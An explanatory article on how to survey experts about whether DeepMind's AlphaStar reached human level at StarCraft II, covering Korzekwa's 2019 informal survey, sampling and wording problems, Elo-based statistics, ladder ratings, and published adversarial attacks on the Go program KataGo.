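# Surveying experts on whether AI has reached human level in a game: questions, expertise weights and attention checks

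## Why winning a match does not settle whether an AI plays at human level

An AI plays a game at human level when it performs as well as a stated group of people, such as novices, professionals or the best player, under stated conditions. Announcements of an AI's victory often leave out the group or the conditions, so people who watched the same games can reach opposite conclusions about whether the AI reached human level. One way to study this disagreement is to survey people who know the game or know AI. In early 2019, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the progress of AI, ran a small survey about AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind that had just beaten two professional players of the video game StarCraft II. He published the answers in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019).

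### The game and the program

StarCraft II is a strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, usually played in tournaments by two opponents. Each starts with a few workers, who gather the resources needed for buildings. The buildings produce an army, and a player wins by destroying the opponent's buildings. Players call managing the economy "macro" and closely controlling units in battle "micro".

In StarCraft II, both players act at once and without pause, so the opponent keeps building while a player thinks. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and has to send scouts to find out what the other is preparing. The screen shows only part of the map at a time, so a human player also spends effort moving the view, or "camera". Before the game, each player picks one of three races, Terran, Zerg or Protoss, which have different units and call for different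 strategies. Most professionals specialise in one. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, Dave Churchill, a computer scientist who had run an annual StarCraft AI tournament for a decade, likened the game to playing chess and soccer at the same time.

DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes a neural network that first learned to imitate players from a large collection of human games. DeepMind then had many versions of the network play one another for 14 days, during which a single version could get through up to 200 years of play. To save training time, DeepMind taught AlphaStar only one race, Protoss, against Protoss opponents on one map. AlphaStar's interface also differed from a human's. Instead of using a screen, mouse and keyboard, it received a list of the visible units and their properties from the game and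 sent commands straight back.

### Eleven games

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, who plays as TLO, 5–0. TLO is a Zerg professional, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could play only Protoss. DeepMind described him as a top Zerg player who also played Protoss at Grandmaster level, a rank that only the top 200 players in a region hold. Synced (2019) reported TLO as saying that he had practised for about a hundred games and that his Protoss was "not pro level", though probably still in the top percentile of all players. Both descriptions can be true, but they give rather different impressions of how much the 5–0 win proved.

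A week later, on 19 December, agents with more training won all five games against Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, who does specialise in Protoss. DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players. *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019) gives his rank as 13th in the world. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) also lists him as 13th, but only in the standings of one tournament circuit.

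DeepMind kept all ten results secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. During the broadcast, MaNa played and won one more game, live, against a new agent that saw only about a screen's worth of the map at a time and had to move its camera as a human does. The machine-learning researcher Irpan noted in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) that the agent could not deal with drops, in which a player lands a few units in the enemy's base from the air, and that it wasted time marching its army back and forth across the map.

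That makes ten wins and one loss, with a different agent in every game. The loss is hard to read. Korzekwa lists three things that may have caused it:

- The agent could not cope with the extra work of controlling a camera.
- It had trained too little. It had only as much training as the agents that beat TLO, and in DeepMind's internal games those agents lost 94% of the time to the ones that later beat MaNa.
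- AlphaStar's agents had obvious flaws all along, and MaNa needed six games to find one he could exploit.

Korzekwa thinks the camera and the short training are the likelier explanations for the loss, but he finds the last one hard to dismiss. The December results mean something different under each explanation. If the camera caused the loss, much of the earlier agents' success came from their wider view. If the short training caused it, we can learn almost nothing about those agents from the live game. If the flaws were there from the start, a longer series in December might have ended quite differently.

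### What observers disagreed about

Observers agreed on the scores, the races, the map and the change of camera, but still came to opposite conclusions. PC Gamer's article is titled *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss players*, while Young's is titled *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*. A lecturer teaching a course on AI and games at American University devoted the next class or two to the matches, and *DeepMind AlphaStar (Starcraft II bot) roundup* divides the discussion into what the result shows, whether it shows what DeepMind claimed, and what it means for AI. Much of the wider argument divides similarly, into how strong the agent was, whether it and the humans played under comparable conditions, and what the win showed about AI.

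Five straight wins are decent but limited evidence of strength. A player with an even chance in every game will win five in a row once in 32 attempts, on average. Agents that would win fewer than about 55% of their games against MaNa would do so less than 5% of the time. So the agents in the December match were probably better than even against MaNa, in this matchup and on this map, but the result cannot distinguish a true win rate of 65% from one of 99%.

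A match result also doesn't cover games that nobody played. Nobody had watched AlphaStar play a professional on another map or with another race, and no human had met the same agent twice. Some of Irpan's friends wanted to see a long series against a single agent, to find out whether a professional could learn to exploit it. TLO tweeted that MaNa had no previous experience of his opponent, which played completely unlike a human (reproduced in Newcomb 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*). Korzekwa concluded that the win over MaNa did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general, though it did suggest a broadly high professional level. More games would have narrowed this part of the dispute.

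More games would have done less to settle the dispute over conditions, because people can agree on how many commands AlphaStar gave each second and still disagree about how many a fair contest should allow. In short bursts AlphaStar gave commands faster and more precisely than a human can, and in December it did not have to move a camera. DeepMind maintained that AlphaStar won the matches through better decisions rather than faster clicking or the interface. Korzekwa thought that speed probably won them, but that this was harder to establish than many of DeepMind's critics supposed. Young accepted the conditions but objected to the claim that AlphaStar had played under human-like restrictions.

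Irpan granted that the complaints about speed and camera had merit but still considered the win a real achievement. He noted that nobody had known whether a program could beat a professional at any speed, and that existing programs were nowhere near professional level even when they gave thousands of commands a minute. Korzekwa thought the win showed either that AI can now plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that a game that seemed to demand those abilities does not demand them at a high level. A later 2019 essay, *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, came close to the second reading. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward; AGI is artificial general intelligence.) It credited a later version of AlphaStar with very strong play and superb unit control, but found that its agents carried out a few solid plans and hardly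 reacted to their opponent.

People can hold these positions in different combinations. Someone can think AlphaStar strong, the contest lopsided and the research important, as Irpan roughly did, or think AlphaStar strong but the research a poor guide to general intelligence. Experts disagree too. When DeepMind published results for its later, more restricted version that October, Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* quoted one AI researcher who described it as essentially superhuman and another, Churchill, who said it was not close to world-champion level. If an investigator asks such experts only whether AlphaStar has reached human level, the investigator can't tell whether a "no" reflects a doubt about other maps, an objection to the camera or a view about machine intelligence.

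### Putting the question to a survey

The first choice in designing a survey is the population, the whole group whose views the investigator wants to know. For AlphaStar this could be professional players, researchers who train game-playing AI, or the more than 55,000 people who, by Stokel-Walker's count, watched the broadcast. These groups may well answer differently, so the investigator has to specify which experts the survey is about. The people who reply are called respondents, and they make up the sample. Korzekwa's sample consisted of 20 usable replies from Facebook friends, colleagues and members of an effective altruism group. Statisticians call this a convenience sample because it is drawn from people the investigator can easily reach.

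Sampling error is the difference between sample and population that arises by chance because only some members of the population replied. When respondents are drawn at random, its typical size can be calculated. If a share p of the population would say yes and n people reply, the share in the sample will typically miss p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With opinion evenly divided and 20 replies, that is 11 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about 22 points either way. With 2,000 replies, the margin falls to about 2 points. The error of a convenience sample can't be predicted this way. An AI researcher's friends may share his outlook, and if they do, recruiting a thousand more of them only measures the same skewed opinion more precisely. This is selection bias, and only a different way of finding respondents reduces it.

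Measurement error is the gap between what a respondent's answer records and what the investigator meant to measure. It would remain even if every member of the population replied. Korzekwa, for example, asked people to rate AlphaStar's macro, then found from their comments and from how players write online that the word has at least three somewhat distinct uses. He had not specified one, so he discarded the answers. Match records also contain both sampling error and measurement error. Five games are a small sample of the games that two sides might play, and a count of commands per minute includes keystrokes that change nothing on the map.

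How much an error matters depends on whether the question asks for a fact or a judgement. The race TLO normally plays is on record, so an investigator would ask about it mainly to learn whether the respondent knows it. No record settles how fair the matches were, and respondents may disagree because they saw different things in the games or hold different standards of fairness. The spread of their answers can then be more informative than the average.

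A forecast can be checked later only if its wording fits what happens, and two of Irpan's predictions show how easily it may not. By his own recollection, he said in 2016 that he would have to revise his assumptions about the pace of machine learning if DeepMind beat a professional within a year, and that he expected it to take five to ten. It took just under three years, which was sooner than he expected but not soon enough to meet his condition for revising his assumptions. In February 2019 he predicted that within a year AlphaStar would beat any professional, with any race and on any maps, in a best-of-five series, if DeepMind took away the full-map view and added no other restriction. He gave this better than even odds if DeepMind also capped short bursts at 700 actions per minute. As far as Korzekwa could tell from replays, DeepMind later restricted speed more tightly than that, so the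 later version's failure to beat the very best players doesn't show whether Irpan's forecast was right.

A survey can add to the match records by showing where experts disagree, if it has separate questions about strength, conditions and significance. If respondents rate AlphaStar's strength alike but disagree about the camera conditions, another ten games under the same conditions will not resolve the disagreement. Investigators can also ask how much each consideration affected respondents' judgments, compare people who know StarCraft with people who know AI, and collect written forecasts before the next match so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

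The survey cannot add to the eleven games that respondents have watched. Because they have all seen the same games, they have the same blind spots, and where these mislead them, they will tend to err in the same direction. Averaging their answers removes errors that scatter around the truth but not an error they share, however many people reply. A majority answer also does not establish what the survey's words mean. If seven in ten respondents call the December matches unfair, the investigator has learned how they apply the word to those matches, but still has to find out what they would have accepted as fair.

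## The 2019 survey on AlphaStar

Korzekwa ran his survey in January and February 2019, while people were still arguing about DeepMind's broadcast. He had not yet decided what to investigate, and he wanted to know what people thought of the matches, especially which factors they believed had determined the outcomes. He calls the survey informal. His article summarises a few results in the main text and covers each question in an appendix.

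### Who answered

Besides his friends and colleagues, Korzekwa invited a few people from a Facebook group on effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, whose members often take an interest in AI. He received 22 submissions, which he thought wasn't bad for a questionnaire of that length. One question was an attention check, included only to catch people who were joking or not paying attention. Korzekwa removed the submissions of the two people who got it wrong, which left 20 usable responses. A single check will miss some careless respondents, so passing it is only weak evidence that someone read every question.

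Five of the people who filled out the survey had some affiliation with AI Impacts. Korzekwa removed two respondents, and it isn't clear whether either was among those five, so people affiliated with the organisation gave between three and five of the 20 usable responses, or 15% to 25%. That range doesn't include friends who may have talked to him about the matches.

Respondents also rated their own expertise, with a mean of 4.6 out of 10 for StarCraft II and 4.9 for AI. With 20 respondents, a mean of 4.6 allows at most ten people to have rated themselves 9 or 10 in the game, and then only if nearly everyone else chose zero. It is much more likely that most respondents knew the game moderately well or hardly at all. Korzekwa mentions no professional player among them, and he says in the same article that he is not an expert on the game himself. Because these are self-ratings, two people with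 the same expertise may also have given different scores.

### Fairness and strength

The survey asked how fair the AlphaStar matches were. Korzekwa shows the question as a screenshot of the form and the answers as a chart. His one-sentence summary is that people thought the match was unfair and favoured AlphaStar. He gives no average or count in the text.

The question covered all the matches together, although TLO was playing off-race and only the live game had a camera restriction. Someone who thought the first ten games were lopsided and the last one was reasonable had to give a single answer. The result therefore shows which side respondents thought had the advantage, but not which games they had in mind or what they objected to.

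Korzekwa then asked how AlphaStar's overall performance compared with that of the best humans, on a scale from 0 ("AlphaStar is much worse") to 10 ("AlphaStar is much better"). AlphaStar had consistently beaten professionals, so he found it interesting that some respondents did not think the outcome alone was enough to rate it at least as good as the best humans.

Respondents could have had more than one sensible reason for giving a low rating. MaNa was a strong professional but not the best player in the world, so beating him five times is only weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against the best. A respondent might also have marked AlphaStar down for its speed, or for the way it lost the live game. A later page by Korzekwa (2020) has a similar ambiguity. Its table, which compares humans and AI on their direct ability to beat one another, has AI passing from beginner to superhuman in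 StarCraft by 2018. But Korzekwa warns that AlphaStar would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a human. Two respondents with identical views of the games could have given ratings several points apart because one counted AlphaStar's speed as part of its performance and the other discounted it.

A third question used the same scale to compare AlphaStar's micro with that of the best humans. Under this heading, Korzekwa reports that respondents unanimously thought AlphaStar's micro was an important factor in the outcome, which doesn't quite answer the question of who had the better micro. A respondent could think micro decided the games because AlphaStar was far better at it, or because it was slightly better and small differences in battle add up. In the main text, he writes that "nearly everyone" thought AlphaStar gave commands faster and more accurately than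 humans and that this advantage was important. The two statements are compatible, since speed and accuracy are only part of micro, but he reports unanimity only in the first.

### The discarded "macro" question

Korzekwa discarded the ratings of "macro" because the word had three or more meanings, which he does not list. Players commonly use it for running the economy and keeping up production, but some people use it more broadly to include what a player chooses to build, or strategy as a whole.

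How a respondent understood "macro" could easily change the rating. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar kept its production going during the battle that probably won it the game, so a respondent who took macro to mean production could reasonably have scored it highly. One who took it to mean strategy might have thought of the live game, in which AlphaStar failed to deal with a simple tactic, and scored it lower. The average of those two scores would not measure either production or strategy.

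He was right to discard the answers, because he couldn't tell from a number on a 0 to 10 scale which meaning the respondent had in mind. He could have avoided the problem by defining the word on the form, or by trying the questions on two or three players first. He noticed it only because people left comments. Other words on the form, such as "fair" and "best humans", could have caused the same problem without anyone mentioning it.

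### Whether the result came early

Respondents next said whether they had expected to see AlphaStar's level of performance by this time. One had expected it earlier, eight at around that time and seven later, while four had no expectation.

Respondents who had expected this level of play earlier or later than it came also said by how many years. Korzekwa counted early expectations as negative numbers, late ones as positive and "around this time" as zero. He left out the four respondents without an expectation and weighted the rest by expertise. On average, respondents had expected this level of play nine months later than it came. The median respondent had expected it at about the time it happened, since the eighth and ninth of the 16 ordered answers are both "around this time".

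Without weights, an average surprise of nine months across 16 people adds up to 12 years, and nearly all of it has to come from the seven who had expected a longer wait. They would average a little under two years each, which fits Korzekwa's remark that some respondents had not expected AlphaStar's performance for a year or two. He concluded that the answers did not show much surprise.

That conclusion depends on what people remembered. They answered after hearing the result, and people who know how something turned out tend to recall having expected it. DeepMind's public statements had given little sign of an early win. In March 2018, DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals said he did not know whether the agent would be able to beat the best players. On 3 November, asked at a Blizzard convention whether people could play against it that day, he said it was still a bit early in the research. AlphaStar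 beat TLO less than six weeks later. Some of the eight who chose "around this time" may have foreseen this, but others may have misremembered what they had expected.

It was also unclear which earlier expectation the question referred to. Korzekwa thinks some respondents probably expected a longer wait until they learned in 2016 that DeepMind was working on the game. They could truthfully answer "later than now" based on what they expected in 2015, or "around this time" based on what they expected in 2018.

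### When an AI would win without the advantages

The survey's main forecast asked how many years it would be until people saw, in public, an agent that:

- received only screen pixels as input, as a human player does;
- had human-level reaction speed and a human-level number of actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of how fast a player gives commands;
- was "very clearly better than the best humans".

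Korzekwa wanted to describe an AI that would convince almost anybody that StarCraft II was a solved game, and for reasons other than "boring" ones such as superior speed.

Most respondents expected such an agent in about two years, a few thought it would take a little longer, and two thought much longer. The median was two years and the expertise-weighted mean a little under four. The two long forecasts probably explain most of the difference, so the median is the better guide to what the typical respondent thought. If all 20 respondents had counted equally and 18 had answered two years, the other two would have had to answer about 20 years each to produce that mean.

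Korzekwa did not think he had worded the forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers. He doesn't say which words bothered him, but several are ambiguous. "Human-level" APM could mean the speed of an average player or of the fastest professional, and it is also unclear whether the limit applies to a whole game or to each burst of commands. "Very clearly better" is not defined by a number of games or a winning margin.

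Korzekwa compared the answers with a more careful survey of experts that AI Impacts had run in 2016. The median respondent in that survey gave a 50% chance that, by 2021, an agent that received only a video of the screen would be able to beat top human players at least half the time. Two years from early 2019 is also 2021, and Korzekwa found the two surveys broadly in agreement. They agree less closely than the dates suggest, because the 2019 respondents were forecasting a harder achievement for about the same date: being very clearly better than the best players, rather than winning half of one's games against top players. The 2016 figure also refers to a 50% chance, while the 2019 question asked for a single number of years without specifying how sure people needed to be.

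Later events did not match the median respondent's forecast. In the summer of 2019, DeepMind put a version of AlphaStar with camera and speed restrictions on the game's European servers, where it reached the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, according to Scientific American. That puts it among the best 135 or so, which is very strong but well short of the survey's description. No agent seems to have met the whole description by early 2021, and DeepMind had apparently stopped working on the game by then.

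This exposes another weakness in the wording. Respondents were predicting when people would *see* such an agent, so they had to forecast whether anyone would choose to build one as well as whether anyone could. Someone who was right about the technology could still be wrong about DeepMind's plans, and we can't tell from the answers which they misjudged.

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match under very similar conditions in League of Legends, a game for two teams of five. Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, would play the champion team T1. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would watch a monitor through a camera and would react and click no faster than a professional. The match still had no date in April 2026. The proposal doesn't show whether the StarCraft forecast was right, but it suggests that playing from the screen at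 human speed was still unproven seven years after respondents predicted it would take about two.

### What decided the matches

Respondents next rated how important each of 12 considerations was in determining the outcome of the matches against MaNa, on a scale from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). AlphaStar's peak APM and camera control ranked as the two most important, and the choice of map and of professional player as the two least important. Korzekwa plots the expertise-weighted mean for each consideration in a chart, but in the text he names only these four and gives no values.

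An importance rating doesn't show whether a factor helped or hurt AlphaStar. A respondent could rate camera control highly because its absence helped AlphaStar win in December, because it hurt AlphaStar in the live game, or for both reasons.

Respondents gave the map a low rating, which means they did not think the particular map explained why AlphaStar beat MaNa. They may still have expected AlphaStar to play worse on a different map, since DeepMind had trained it on only one. The rating for the choice of player is also ambiguous. Respondents may have thought that AlphaStar would have beaten other professionals of MaNa's standard, or only that nothing peculiar to MaNa decided the games.

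In a second set of ratings, respondents judged how important the same 12 considerations, and several more, were to AlphaStar as a benchmark for AI progress in general. This was perhaps the more interesting question for an organisation that studies AI progress, because a factor can decide a match and still have little bearing on what the match shows about AI. Korzekwa gives the weighted means in another chart but does not discuss them.

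He recalculated the means for both sets of importance ratings, weighting by StarCraft expertise alone, then by AI expertise alone, and then not weighting by expertise at all. The means hardly changed. People with more and less expertise may have given similar ratings, or the weights may have been too similar to matter. He reports no such check for the forecasts, where one heavily weighted pessimist could have moved the mean by a year or more.

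The remaining questions were open-ended. Korzekwa writes that the answers were thoughtful and shaped his thinking, especially early in the project, but he does not summarise them.

### What is missing from the published record

Korzekwa did not publish the wording of the attention check, so readers can't judge how hard it was to fail, or whether an attentive person might have failed it by misreading. He also doesn't say how he combined each respondent's two self-ratings into a weight, though he may have added or averaged them. As of August 2026, his article did not link to the full form or the individual responses. He did share a spreadsheet of results from AlphaStar's internal games, but he may have had good reason to keep the survey responses private, since he knew most of the 20 respondents.

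Without the individual responses, readers can't check whether the people who called the matches unfair also rated peak APM highly, or whether those who knew StarCraft well disagreed with those who knew AI. He also doesn't say how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate is unknown. People with strong feelings about the matches were probably more willing to fill in a long form about them, but readers can't tell from the published numbers how much this affected the results.

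### How far the answers can be trusted

The survey is most convincing where respondents hardly disagreed. If the 20 respondents had been a random sample of a larger group, their unanimity about micro would suggest that fewer than about 14% of that group thought otherwise, because with more dissenters than that, the chance of getting 20 agreeing answers would be less than 5%. They were not a random sample, so 14% is a best case. Still, it would be surprising if a wider survey of people who had followed the matches found that most of them thought micro unimportant.

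It is less clear how much we can learn about the games from this agreement. People began arguing about AlphaStar's speed as soon as DeepMind released the replays, and the survey went out while they were still arguing. Respondents who knew StarCraft only moderately well may have picked up the explanation from the critics instead of working it out from the games. If so, the 20 answers are closer to a few repeated opinions than to 20 separate judgements. The critics may have been right, but Korzekwa's later study of the replays is much better evidence for that than the survey.

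The survey tells us very little about questions that divided respondents. Seven of 20 (35%) had expected AlphaStar's level of play to come later. Even with a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 59%, so the survey can't show whether the timing surprised a small minority or most people. Splitting the sample into those who knew the game and those who knew AI would have left groups of perhaps ten and made the intervals even wider.

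These limitations mattered little for Korzekwa's purpose, which was to choose what to study. Based on the answers, he chose speed and the camera, which he then examined himself. A small, unrepresentative survey is good enough for choosing a topic, because he would have discovered a bad suggestion when he looked at the replays. The more serious risk was that the sample would overlook something. The list of 12 considerations included only what its author had thought of, and 20 people from overlapping circles might all have missed a factor that a professional player would have noticed at once. The open-ended questions let respondents add to the list, but not factors that nobody in the sample knew enough about the game to recognize.

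## What "better than the best humans" means

When Korzekwa asked respondents to compare AlphaStar with "the best humans", they had to decide which humans he meant, and whether "better" meant winning slightly more than half the games, winning nearly all of them, or having no weakness that a person could exploit. They also had to decide roughly how many games would be enough to show that the AI was better, and whether the human should have a chance to study it first. People who agree on what happened in a match can still give different ratings because they decided these points differently.

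### Which humans

In January 2019 it was fairly easy to name the best StarCraft II player. PC Gamer's *At Katowice, 20-year-old Serral took a shot at becoming the greatest StarCraft* (2019) describes how Serral, a Finnish player, dominated 2018 and ended the year as the first non-Korean to win the world championship.

MaNa was a long way behind Serral on the circuit where both competed. Liquipedia's *2018 StarCraft II World Championship Series Circuit* lists Serral first with 14,090 points and MaNa 13th with 1,780, including 1,400 from a single second place. TLO shared 42nd place with 400. The points exaggerate differences in skill, because the winner of a main circuit event received 3,000 and the runner-up less than half of that, and Serral won all four. But MaNa's rank also makes him look stronger than he was, because South Korea had separate standings. According to Upcomer's *Lineup, groups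 announced for StarCraft II WCS Global Playoffs at Blizzcon*, only the top eight in each standings reached the world title playoffs, so MaNa did not qualify.

A respondent who took "the best humans" to mean professionals in general could say that AlphaStar had convincingly beaten a good one. Someone who meant the ten best players in the world, or Serral alone, had no direct result to judge from, because AlphaStar had not played any of them.

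An agent that beats the 13th-ranked StarCraft player won't necessarily beat the 14th. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's full account of the later AlphaStar, describes the game as full of cycles, in which one strategy beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. An agent's style could therefore work against MaNa but fail against someone ranked below him.

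### What five straight wins rule out

Chess organisations use Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, to turn results into a measure of relative strength. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected share of wins, ignoring draws, is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

and a player who wins a share p of the games therefore has a lead of

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 191 points gives 75%.

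An agent that wins each game with probability p wins five in a row with probability p⁵. That drops below 5% when p is below 0.05^(1/5), or 0.549, which is where the earlier figure of about 55% for the match against MaNa comes from. At one-sided 95% confidence, the 5–0 score therefore establishes a lead of only about 35 Elo points. Longer winning streaks rule out more, but the number of games rises quickly:

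| True win rate | Elo lead | Straight wins needed to rule out anything lower |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 |
| 60% | 70 | 6 |
| 75% | 191 | 11 |
| 90% | 382 | 29 |
| 99% | 798 | 299 |

A respondent who counts any edge as "better" could accept five straight wins as reasonable evidence that AlphaStar was better than MaNa. One who requires the AI to win nine games in ten would need 29 straight wins, and nobody had played that many. Small advantages are even harder to establish, because the stronger side often loses and few professionals would agree to play enough serious games against a program. If an agent's true win rate is 55%, an investigator needs about 600 games for an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it wins more than half its games.

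These calculations assume that the chance of winning is the same in every game, but MaNa faced a different agent from DeepMind's training league each time. The chance of a 5–0 score was therefore the product of the five agents' chances of beating him. The limit of 55% still holds for the average of those chances, because five numbers with a lower average can't have a product of 5% or more. But an individual agent's chance could be lower. Four agents that always beat MaNa and a fifth that beat him one time in 20 would also produce a 5–0 score 5% of the time.

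DeepMind could reply that "AlphaStar" was the whole mixture of agents, so drawing a new agent for each game is a fair test. That is reasonable, and human professionals also vary their strategy from game to game. But the score is then weak evidence of how any single agent would have done over a long series, which is what some of Irpan's friends wanted to see.

### Two causes of a low rating

Someone in January 2019 could have rated AlphaStar below the best humans even with no complaints about its speed or its view of the map. Suppose the respondent thought Serral would beat MaNa in three games out of four, a lead of 191 Elo points. If AlphaStar's true win rate against MaNa was 55%, it was about 156 points weaker than Serral and would have beaten him in about 29% of games. If its win rate against MaNa was 90%, it was 191 points stronger than Serral and would have beaten him in 75% of games.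 AlphaStar's five wins against MaNa are compatible with both rates, so a cautious respondent could choose 4 on the scale and a confident one 8, even if both considered the match perfectly fair.

A respondent who marked AlphaStar down for its speed might also have chosen 4, even if they were sure it would beat Serral. A match against Serral under the December conditions could change the cautious respondent's mind, but it would not change the mind of the one who objected to the speed.

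To tell the two apart, Korzekwa could have asked how many games out of 100 AlphaStar would win against Serral under the December conditions, and then asked the same question with AlphaStar's speed and camera restricted.

### The ladder test

The restricted version of AlphaStar that played on the European ladder in the summer of 2019 provided better evidence of strength. The ladder is the online system that matches players of similar skill. This version had a separate agent for each of the three races.

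The ladder gives each player a match-making rating, or MMR, which works much like Elo. Each of the final agents played 30 games. Vinyals and colleagues report that the Protoss agent won 25 and was rated 6,275, the Terran agent won 18 and was rated 6,048, and the Zerg agent won 18 and was rated 5,835. All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, and DeepMind claimed that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

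The top 0.2% of the server's 90,000 ranked players is still 180 people. The percentages for each race put roughly 60 players above the Protoss agent and more than 200 above the Zerg agent. Percentiles also hide large differences in skill near the top. The Protoss agent was at the 99.93rd percentile and the Zerg agent at the 99.76th, but the Protoss agent was rated 440 points higher. By Blizzard's formula, which is slightly different from Elo's, it would be expected to win about 78% of games between them. Percentiles are easy to gain lower on the scale. An earlier agent that had only learned to imitate human games already ranked above 84% of players.

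The most useful comparison is with TLO, who was a professional player. Vinyals and colleagues tested their method of calculating ratings on his 200 most recent games and got 6,334, almost exactly his ladder rating of 6,336. All three AlphaStar agents were rated lower. The same formula gives the Protoss agent a 46% chance of beating a player with TLO's rating, the Terran agent 31% and the Zerg agent 19%. TLO was far below Serral in the previous year's standings, so the ladder ratings do not support a claim that AlphaStar was better than the best humans. Korzekwa had reached a similar view before DeepMind published anything. From replays and from accounts that players suspected of being AlphaStar, he estimated that it was beating most Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

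However, thirty games determine a rating only to within about 250 to 300 points either way, so the Protoss agent may well have been stronger than TLO, while the Zerg agent almost certainly was not. The ratings by opponent's race are even less precise. The Zerg agent's rating of 6,500 against other Zerg players is based on six games, and its rating of 5,531 against Terran players is based on ten.

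A rating also depends on the pool of opponents. In January, DeepMind had estimated from games against its other agents that its camera-using agents were above 7,000 MMR, and MaNa then beat a prototype. The summer version was different, so its lower rating doesn't prove that the January estimate was wrong. Still, results against other programs don't reliably show how an agent will do against people, who may play in ways none of the programs has learned.

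Scientific American reported that the ladder version could not beat the best player in the world. Within days, players were saying online that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1 at Blizzard's annual convention. Even if that is right, it is weak evidence about who was stronger, since a player with an even chance in each game wins at least four out of five 19% of the time. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on AlphaStar's true win rate is 34%. Still, someone who defines "better" as beating the champion in a match might say that AlphaStar had now done it.

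### Strong on average, with a weakness

Even a very high rating would not satisfy everyone. Korzekwa watched ladder replays from accounts suspected to be AlphaStar and saw it trap its own units in its base with buildings, crowd an army into a dangerous bottleneck, and stick with tactics that were not working. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO said he had seen it blow up its own units. Humans make mistakes too, but Korzekwa notes that professionals do not win tournaments by getting an opponent to make the same obvious mistake over and over. On this view, an agent with such flaws is not better than the best humans, even if it wins most of its games.

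The strongest evidence for this view comes from Go, a board game in which programs had been beating the best humans for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they call adversarial policies, solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders. In the best-known attack, KataGo forms a large ring of stones and leaves it undefended when its opponent is about to capture it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attackers had never trained against, and human experts could learn it and consistently beat the programs without a computer's help.

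A single rating can't represent results like these. Suppose KataGo would beat the human champion in 99% of ordinary games. Elo's formula multiplies odds, so an attacker that beats KataGo 97% of the time should beat the champion in more than 99.9% of games. But an attacker that plays poor Go would lose to the champion. The three then form a cycle, so no set of ratings can rank them correctly.

The usual reply is that KataGo is still the stronger Go player and merely has a flaw. Wang and colleagues still call it superhuman, and conclude that superhuman systems can fail in surprising ways. This view has considerable merit. A champion who has not heard of the attack will still lose to KataGo, which plays ordinary positions as well as ever. Nobody has been able to test a human champion the same way, by training an opponent on thousands of games against a copy of her that never learns. Such an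 opponent might well find a weakness in her play too.

But a human who lost a ring of stones this way would be on guard the next time, whereas KataGo keeps losing the same way until somebody retrains it, and retraining has not fully worked. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that the weakness survived in versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of games against the network of December 2023 when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from this attacker, and from one that used a different trick, to the training data. The researchers then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

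The fall from over 97% to 56% suggests that the repairs made the attacks harder, although the settings differed. But the attacker still succeeded more than half the time, and it only had to find a new variation on a known trick.

AlphaStar's training included a similar defence. DeepMind trained "exploiter" agents to find weaknesses in the main agents, so the main agents could learn to correct them. The exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. KataGo's example gives some reason for caution, because a program can learn to beat every attacker it has faced and still lose to a new one. Churchill made a similar criticism in 2019, saying AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

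The disagreement is largely about whether "better" refers to results against opponents playing normally or against the opponent best prepared to beat you. The first reading seems more natural for a rating of overall playing strength, and on that reading KataGo is better than the best humans. But Korzekwa's forecasting question described an AI that would persuade almost anybody that StarCraft was a solved game. An agent that a well-informed professional could beat every time would not persuade many people.

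### Whether the human may study the AI first

Human experts who have learned the ring attack consistently beat KataGo, but they would lose without it. The same human can therefore win or lose against the same program depending on whether the contest allows preparation.

Professionals usually prepare for important opponents by watching their past games. MaNa could not do this in December 2018, since nobody outside DeepMind had seen AlphaStar play a professional. By the time he won the live game in January, he had at least played five games against related agents. The ladder test went further by hiding AlphaStar's identity. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of testing after 50 games because players had worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. Hiding the program was a sensible way to measure its strength against people playing normally, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that it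 did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

A respondent who thinks preparation is part of being a top player could say that AlphaStar never faced a top human at full strength. Another could object that AlphaStar didn't prepare specifically for MaNa either, so neither side had an advantage. Both views are reasonable, so a survey question would have to specify how long the human has to prepare against the AI and whether its developers may retrain it during that time.

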